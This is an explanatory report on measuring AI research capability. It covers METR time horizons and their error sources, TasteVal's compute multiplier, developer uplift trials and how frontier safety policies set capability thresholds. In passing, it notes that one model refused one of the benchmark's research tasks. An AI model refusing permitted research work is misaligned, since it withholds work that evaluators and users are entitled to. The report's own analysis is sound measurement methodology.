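METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

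At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The new figures are roughly consistent with the old suite. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give the best models about 46 hours by September. This agreement only modestly supports either number, because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain.

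Models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers didn't consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had to go back to having experts judge the designs, since no program can check whether an evaluation is worth running. Similarly, developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a computer checks the answer, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

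Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of this weakness in 2025. They scored the "messiness" of their longer tasks by counting how many of 16 features of untidy real work each had, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. Success rates had risen about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but none of the tasks was as messy as research.

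### Why long tasks rest on estimates

In the January suite, METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated times for the other 26.

The reason is mostly cost. Two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts in the first study combined. At $144 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues use for a software engineer at Google, that is about $460,000. This assumes that every baseliner succeeds, but on METR's longer tasks often fewer than half did, so the real cost could be twice as high. Two baselines for each of fifty month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. At the current doubling time, the best models' horizon would grow from one week to one month in about seven months.

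Longer tasks are also harder to score. Kwa and colleagues note that realistic difficult work often has success criteria too complex for a program to check, so METR would have to pay for graders as well as baseliners.

METR researcher Alexander Barry analyzed how reliable estimates of task length are (METR, 2026). He compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80 percent of individual attempts came within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates came within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours might therefore easily take four hours or 64.

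Such errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those that METR overestimated. Barry simulated the effect by adding more noise to the estimates and extrapolating backwards. He found that correcting for it might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though he stresses that this is very uncertain. As a cruder check, he treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15 percent, so a few wild overestimates can't explain why those horizons are so long.

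Barry also found that failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When he changed all of those failures to successes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end.

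A few tasks can matter even more. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, to a little over seven hours, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few published machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and METR's wide intervals already allow for it.

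### The failures METR leaves out

METR discards failed attempts by humans, although it counts those by models. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful human attempts. They give the total number of attempts as 454 in one place and 558 in another, so they left out between 37 and 49 percent.

METR also fitted the same curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, as if they were a model. This gave a human horizon of 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours on each task. OpenAI's o3, which METR measured at 94 minutes in April 2025, would already have been slightly ahead.

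Kwa and colleagues think 1.5 hours is far too low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or for leaving a hard task for one likely to earn them more. Some baseliners also lacked the expertise for a particular task. The 1.5 hours therefore shouldn't be read as a limit on what skilled people can do, but that doesn't justify ignoring every failure. If a task depends partly on a lucky guess, the people who finish it are the ones who guessed right early, so their times understate its length. A model that solves the task then gets too little credit. This bias lowers the models' horizons, whereas noise in the estimates tends to raise them.

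Human failures also complicate the use of a fixed success rate. If only 15 percent of professionals complete a type of 16-hour task, a model that completes 20 percent is better at it than they are, even if the model's 50 percent horizon is four hours. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues on these grounds that METR's measure understates progress towards human-level performance. The post predicts that the horizon at which models match people will grow hyperbolically, and so become infinite at a finite date. Kwa and colleagues accept that a machine able to do everything experts can do, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a machine appeared. But forecasting the date would require reliable human success rates, and METR's pay scheme distorted the ones it has. The post also acknowledges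 that the current baselines aren't good enough for an accurate prediction.

### Is a longer task harder?

Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take programmers about two seconds and GPT-5 can complete tasks that take them about three hours, and calls the second group 5,400 times "harder". That figure is the ratio of the human times, which is a useful measure of difficulty for models only if tasks become harder for them at a steady rate as the human time grows.

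Nguyen and Fithian used the 228-task suite to test METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They fitted the shape of the relationship to the models' results and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

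The time people spend reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer may explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of METR's recordings and found that these activities took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. An easy task with long instructions can therefore take as long as a harder one with short instructions.

The flat stretch matters little for today's best models, which passed it long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off or climb steeply again beyond 30 hours, and that METR's usual method wouldn't detect this. The longest tasks in the November update are in that range.

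They also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it solved, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, the two sets of values were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how the models compare, even if some of the times it gives are wrong.

Human time may be a worse measure of difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which it poorly predicted models' success at understanding videos and at a broad range of paid work. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

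### How errors affect the trend

Most of these problems affect the length of a horizon more than the speed at which horizons grow. In a late-November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to METR's results. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

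The reason is simple. Multiplying every human time by a constant c multiplies every horizon by c as well, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

so every point on METR's logarithmic chart moves up or down by the same distance and the slope stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, who finished them faster than typical professionals would. Suppose horizons seem to have grown from 4 minutes to 17 hours, which is eight doublings, but the 17-hour tasks would take typical professionals 34 hours. Horizons would then have doubled nine times in the same period, and the doubling time would be 11 percent shorter than it appears. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias with the published data and asked METR for more.

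METR has defended its results in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. In his January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa still stood by the core results but thought many readers overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. Barry's variations mostly lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons, but reasonable variations generally kept them within METR's published intervals.

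This is a sound defence of the trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months, which hardly matters for a forecast of the next decade. But an error of that size matters a great deal to a manager deciding whether to give a model a two-day job, who would probably also want a success rate well above 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because they would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result.

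### OpenAI's and Google's internal work

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well models do the work that the companies' own staff give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with 80 percent horizons on METR's scale. For the same models, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam uses an estimate of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

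The larger ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a measurement by METR. By Barry's figures, Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes in early 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown to about four and a half hours by September, or 22 times OpenAI's internal figure. That ratio is much closer to the 33-fold gap that Naam found for the same models.

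Part of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is measured. In METR's comparison, outsiders took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's software to fix the same problems. If OpenAI measures a task by how long its own researchers would need, the task will appear much shorter than on METR's scale. That difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold, although METR's comparison covered only four problems.

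Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. Even a few of these can greatly shorten a horizon measured at 80 percent success. The invented model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1 succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks. If 15 percent of requests of every length are impossible, it has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which it does only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its measured 80 percent horizon therefore falls from one hour to 15 minutes, although its ability is the same. METR avoids this problem by checking that a person can complete each task.

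Despite these explanations, the internal figures are just as relevant to an employer, because its staff also know their own systems and sometimes ask for things that can't be done. The gap also reflects weaknesses in the models. METR found that the models' performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of running an automatic check, and Faisal reports the same weakness in OpenAI's own data on work that requires judgment.

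Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. A constant difference between researchers and outsiders can't explain this, for the same reason that a constant error doesn't change METR's doubling time. Staff may be giving better models harder and vaguer work, so the internal tasks change while METR's stay fixed until its next update. Or models may be improving faster on checkable tasks than on research. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by keeping a sample of its June tasks and running each new model on them.

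## AI research skill: experts compared by computing time

METR scores each task as a success or a failure when it calculates time horizons, but much of AI research has no set endpoint. Someone who makes a model train 10 percent faster can always look for another 10 percent. For such work, evaluators can give experts and AI systems the same resources and compare how much progress each makes. Which does better may depend on how much time or money the evaluators allow.

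### RE-Bench and the time limit

In 2024, METR's RE-Bench gave human experts and AI agents the same research engineering tasks. The agents did better on small time budgets and the experts on large ones (METR, 2026). The agents' returns diminished faster, so an evaluator could make either side win by choosing the time limit.

Since agents did best in short attempts, an evaluator could also run several and keep the best result. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode about the benchmark, reports that this helped the agents considerably, but not enough to match the top experts. A possible explanation, from METR's proposal, is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they mostly find the same ones again in a second run.

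In July 2026, METR proposed using the crossing point as a measure. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which hiring people becomes more cost-effective. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After runs that cost more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

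No expert did a timed attempt for this comparison. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the contest, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, for each 1 percent improvement. A language model's estimates from the contest's records were roughly similar. METR calls these figures highly uncertain. It also says the measure will stop working if agents stay ahead of experts at every budget, because their curves will never cross.

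### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses computing time as the budget. It was designed to measure research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal sets the problem, so it tests only experimental design and interpretation.

The person or model taking the test acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments but never writes code. A separate agent, the Coder, carries out each experiment and reports the results without comment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Another model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. This keeps a good programmer with poor ideas from outscoring a good scientist.

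Each run has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, and 120 hours of total working time. Only time when the processor is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using up computing time.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The Researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, but the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must decide whether that is worthwhile, how to remove spam and menus, and which of these questions to test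 with an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Opus 4.8 wrote all the experts' code, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

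### The compute multiplier

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing two Researchers need to reach the same score:

M = (expert's GPU hours to reach score s) / (model's GPU hours to reach score s)

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so *s* is the final score of the worse run, which counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert and the model each have a budget of 40 hours. If the expert does worse and the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model does worse and the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

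Each model does each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the model's multipliers, first within each task and then across tasks. A model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another therefore scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 percent interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
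| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task and attempted the other seven. Scoring everyone on those seven tasks gives it a multiplier of 2.25, which is almost the same.

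The comparison favors the human experts because their reference score is the best of about three attempts, while each model's score is the average of all six of its runs. A typical expert would have scored below 1, so models that roughly match the baseline are probably better than most of the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited.

The format may have held the experts back, though rejected experiments probably don't explain much of the gap. The experts had an average of 5.6 experiments rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because their descriptions left out details. But rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice.

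### Equal computing, unequal cost

Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, while the experts cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Computing, at $2.50 an hour, made up roughly $100 of each figure, which is about 1 percent of an expert's cost and more than a third of the model's.

For the price of one expert, someone could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result, but those runs would use 1,280 GPU hours instead of 40. Computing time is a more useful measure than price for a company whose experiments cost more than its researchers, while the $9,123 matters more to a small laboratory with cheap experiments.

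The multiplier also doesn't account for how much a model thinks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that couldn't sit idle during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens. It was 1.38 times as efficient with computing as the ordinary version, though the difference could be chance, and each run cost 53 percent more. Developers can probably raise the multiplier by spending more on thinking. The experts also had time to think, with a median of 67 working hours to plan their 40 hours of computing.

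### Measuring models that pass the experts

A model that beats the expert's final score gets a multiplier based only on how quickly it reached that score. If two models both reach it after 20 hours, but one then stalls and the other goes on to double it, both get a multiplier of 2. The scale has a similar problem at the bottom, where every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task.

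Jaffe and Sherburn therefore added GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as references. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the experts the release date of Opus 4.8. They use models that can be compared with two references to convert scores from one reference to the other. For example, if a hypothetical model scored 0.8 against the experts and 0.4 against Opus 5.0's best runs, those runs would be twice as efficient as the experts. A newer model that scored 1.5 against those runs would then score 3 against the experts.

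Developers of Go engines used the same approach to compare new engines with old ones, and it has the same weakness. The conversion between two references varied up to ninefold from task to task. The conversion also assumes that the ratio between them is the same at every level of performance, which nobody can check above the experts' best score. If a future model scores 50, it will be far more efficient than Opus 5.0, but that won't mean an expert could have matched its result with 50 times as much computing, because the expert might never have reached it.

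The chain has little effect on the measured speed of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, the multiplier's recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

### Two doubling times

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95 percent interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The models' final scores, measured on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration.

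Both trends can be true because research has diminishing returns. In this invented example, the expert improves quickly at first and then slowly. The last column gives the multiplier for a model that needs all 40 hours to reach the same score.

| Score | Expert's hours to reach it | Model's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

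Suppose new models' final scores double steadily every 14.6 months. As scores rise from 0.35 to 0.7 over 14.6 months, the multiplier doubles about every 11 months. As they rise from 0.7 to 1.0 over the next 7.5 months, the multiplier grows eightfold, doubling every 2.5 months. The multiplier grows much faster even though scores keep doubling at the same rate, because the models have reached the part of the expert's curve where a slightly better result takes many more hours.

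Some of the real acceleration may have the same cause. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, before returns had diminished as much, the multiplier's recent doubling time lengthened. But newer models also make better use of long runs. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the thirtieth hour in 21 percent of its runs, compared with 43 percent for Fable 5.1.

The choice between the two trends greatly affects forecasts. The widely discussed AI Futures Model estimates whether better research taste could by itself make AI progress keep speeding up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the multiplier's recent growth into it, the share of simulations in which this happens rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation. Using the multiplier is defensible because the forecast depends on how much research a company gets from its computing. But if part of the acceleration comes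 from the shape of the experts' curves on eight small tasks, there is no reason to expect the same rate in research at a much larger scale.

### No inventions from either side

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions. Most followed a known recipe or combined published methods, and none contained an invented component. They classified the experts' solutions the same way. Of these, 20 percent followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined published methods, 8 percent altered a published method, and none was an invention. So the test can't show whether experts are better than models at having new ideas. Forty hours on one processor may be too little computing time for anyone to try something risky.

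The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

TasteVal's tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts had also worked with the rule visible, so without new human attempts it's unclear whether hiding it would hurt models more than people.

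Models also did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations, a task with no automatic score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

### Developers who won't work without AI

The experts in TasteVal agreed to think without AI for a few days, but METR has found it increasingly hard to get people to agree to this. In early 2025 it ran a trial with experienced open-source software developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent).

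That trial provided a clear comparison with unassisted work, but it was a single study. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if such effects varied between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeat trials could find anything from 55 percent less time than unassisted work to 193 percent more, even with no further progress in AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that tasks now took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Tasks took the new developers 4 percent less time with AI. Becker and colleagues think the true savings were probably larger, but consider the data very weak evidence for how much larger.

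The main problem was that developers avoided working without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

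Leaving out even a few tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 83, or by about a quarter. Without the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Other problems would remain even if everyone submitted every task. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily report how long a task had taken. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as "now unreliable".

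People also choose different work when they have AI. METR distinguishes between the uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. For example, a developer might use AI to build in two hours a tool that would have taken 20. That is a tenfold gain on the new task, but the developer wouldn't have built the tool without AI because it wasn't worth 20 hours. The gain in value is therefore much less than tenfold, and a trial that only records time won't show the difference.

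### Comparing the users of two models

METR responded by dropping the unassisted group. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

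The calculation is the same as TasteVal's, but with human hours instead of GPU hours. The design solves several of the earlier problems. Participants don't have to give up AI, they can't hold back a task, and because METR counts active working time towards a measured result, they don't have to estimate how long they spent. But it was a pilot on one task with a clear score, so the 1.8 figure may not apply to other research.

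A larger study of the same kind still couldn't show how much AI helps compared with having none, because METR's figure of 1.8 compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6. That figure would be the same whether Opus 4.6 speeds people up or slows them down. If people with Opus 4.6 are three times as fast as people without AI, people with Fable 5 are 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, people with Fable 5 are 1.8 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 slows people to 0.8 times their normal speed, they are about 1.4 times as fast with Fable 5.

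Researchers could multiply the ratios from such comparisons as new models come out, but the first comparison would have to include people working without AI. The early 2025 trial is the obvious candidate. Developers in that trial took 19 percent longer with AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98. But they were working on their own projects, which they knew well, and METR hasn't published a comparison between the tools they used and Opus 4.6. Multiplying 0.84 by later ratios would give a precise-looking number for a group of people and tasks that no study tested.

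Safety policies with thresholds for automated AI research depend on how much AI speeds up that research, and investors and forecasters want to know this too. A direct measurement is missing, so estimates now have to come from less direct evidence. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November claimed AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argues from standard economic assumptions that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. In another, Amy Deng uses 5,305 transcripts of METR's own staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

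METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in May 2026. The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR doubts the effect is that large. People who no longer work without AI have to guess how they would do without it.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a task would have taken a person without AI in 2022, such as 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing someone doing it with the latest tools. This would be cheap, at roughly $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI, but METR's own estimates of task length were often wrong by a factor of three or four. If the interpreter would have taken 20 hours instead of 80, an apparent 80-fold speed-up would be only 20-fold. This error would matter less for comparing models, since the same estimate would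 apply to all of them.

Adding an unassisted group to METR's fixed task would be more reliable. METR has suggested that short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. At the original $150 an hour, eight hours would cost $1,200 per person, or $36,000 for a group of thirty. Refusals would still be a problem, and the people who agreed might be unusually good at working without AI or unusually sceptical of it. Developers who have relied on agents for two years may also be slower without them than they were in 2022. Their results would then show how well people work without their usual tools, which may be a lower standard than the 2025 trial used.

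## Experts as a measure of danger

AI companies' safety policies describe dangerous models by comparing them with people. Under a typical policy, a model is dangerous if it lets a beginner do what used to take a specialist, or if it can do the work of a researcher of a certain seniority. A company that decides its model has reached one of these levels, called capability thresholds, must add safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests or better protection against model theft.

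Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Other developers wrote similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among their shared features a commitment to halt development under certain conditions. GovAI adds that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

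### Novices, experts and research engineers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself with the right equipment. The High level therefore mainly concerns how many people could cause a known kind of harm, while the Critical level mainly concerns how severe the harm could be.

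Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its first threshold, CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use existing weapons (*CB Threat Models*). The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead of their education. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the biological threshold concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors".

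| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training produce known weapons; at the higher level, can replace world-leading specialists in developing new ones | Outside the core threat models of its August 2026 risk report | AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats; at the higher level, enables an expert to develop a new one | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; at the higher level, attacks many well-defended systems without human help | Equals a mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher; at the higher level, a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up |
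| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Automates the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost, or substantially speeds up AI progress |

Only some of these thresholds refer to a kind of person. OpenAI's higher cybersecurity threshold describes what the model can do alone. Whether an attack works doesn't depend on how well a human attacker would have done.

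OpenAI also fixes the date of the comparison. It measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and help to its own researchers against their productivity in 2024. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 likewise used "2023-level online resources", and assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A fixed date prevents the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. Search engines now answer questions with AI, so each new model might add little to what a novice can find online today, even if all the models since 2021 together added a great deal. The disadvantage is that researchers have to recreate the old conditions by taking AI away from people who are used to it, which METR found difficult with software developers.

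### How the wording changed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. Under the 2023 policy, a model crossed the threshold if it succeeded at more than half of a set of tasks that would take a domain expert roughly two to eight hours (*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). This is close to what METR later called a time horizon. In METR's January 2026 measurements, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had horizons within that two-to-eight-hour range.

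Anthropic had replaced this threshold by then. From October 2024, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or if it dramatically accelerated progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split these criteria into two separate levels (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace such a researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

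Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The threshold is now met if AI compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

Researchers' productivity can rise much more than the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose, as an invented example, that with a fixed amount of computing power, the rate of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.4. Doubling their productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32. To double the rate of progress, AI would have to make researchers 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as productive. A company could therefore have much more productive staff and still be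 well below the threshold of doubled progress.

In May 2026 Anthropic also revised CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The earlier version described a model that helped teams with moderate resources and expert members. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new version applies only to a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it leaves out any way a model might help other than substituting for scarce experts.

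The objection seems right. A model that made a team of competent scientists four times as fast, without replacing the rarest specialist, could have crossed the threshold under the old description but might not under the new one. The revised threshold is defined more precisely, but it is probably also harder to reach.

### Why scarce expertise matters

These thresholds assume that the rarity of expertise limits harm. Few specialists want to cause mass casualties, and most people who might want to don't know how. A tool that spreads this expertise can greatly increase the number of people with both the motive and the knowledge, even if it teaches specialists nothing.

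In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people can cause a certain kind of harm, and 10 million others lack only the expertise. If a tool enables just 1 percent of those others, it adds 100,000 capable people, bringing the total to 110,000, or 11 times the original number.

The result depends heavily on that 1 percent. If the tool enabled one in a thousand of the others, the number of capable people would only double. Nobody knows the real share for any weapon, which is why researchers run trials with novices.

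Counting capable people also assumes that a newly capable person is as dangerous as a trained one. A more general version allows for a difference:

R = 1 + (N_new / N_old) × k

R is the factor by which the expected number of attacks rises, and k is how likely a newly enabled person is to attempt and complete an attack, relative to a specialist. With ten newly enabled people for every specialist, R is 11 if k is 1, but 2 if k is 0.1.

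### Skill, materials and intent

One common objection is that knowledge from a screen isn't enough. Laboratory work relies on tacit skills, such as recognizing healthy cells or judging how roughly a sample can be handled, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A novice with perfect written advice may still fail, which would make k small.

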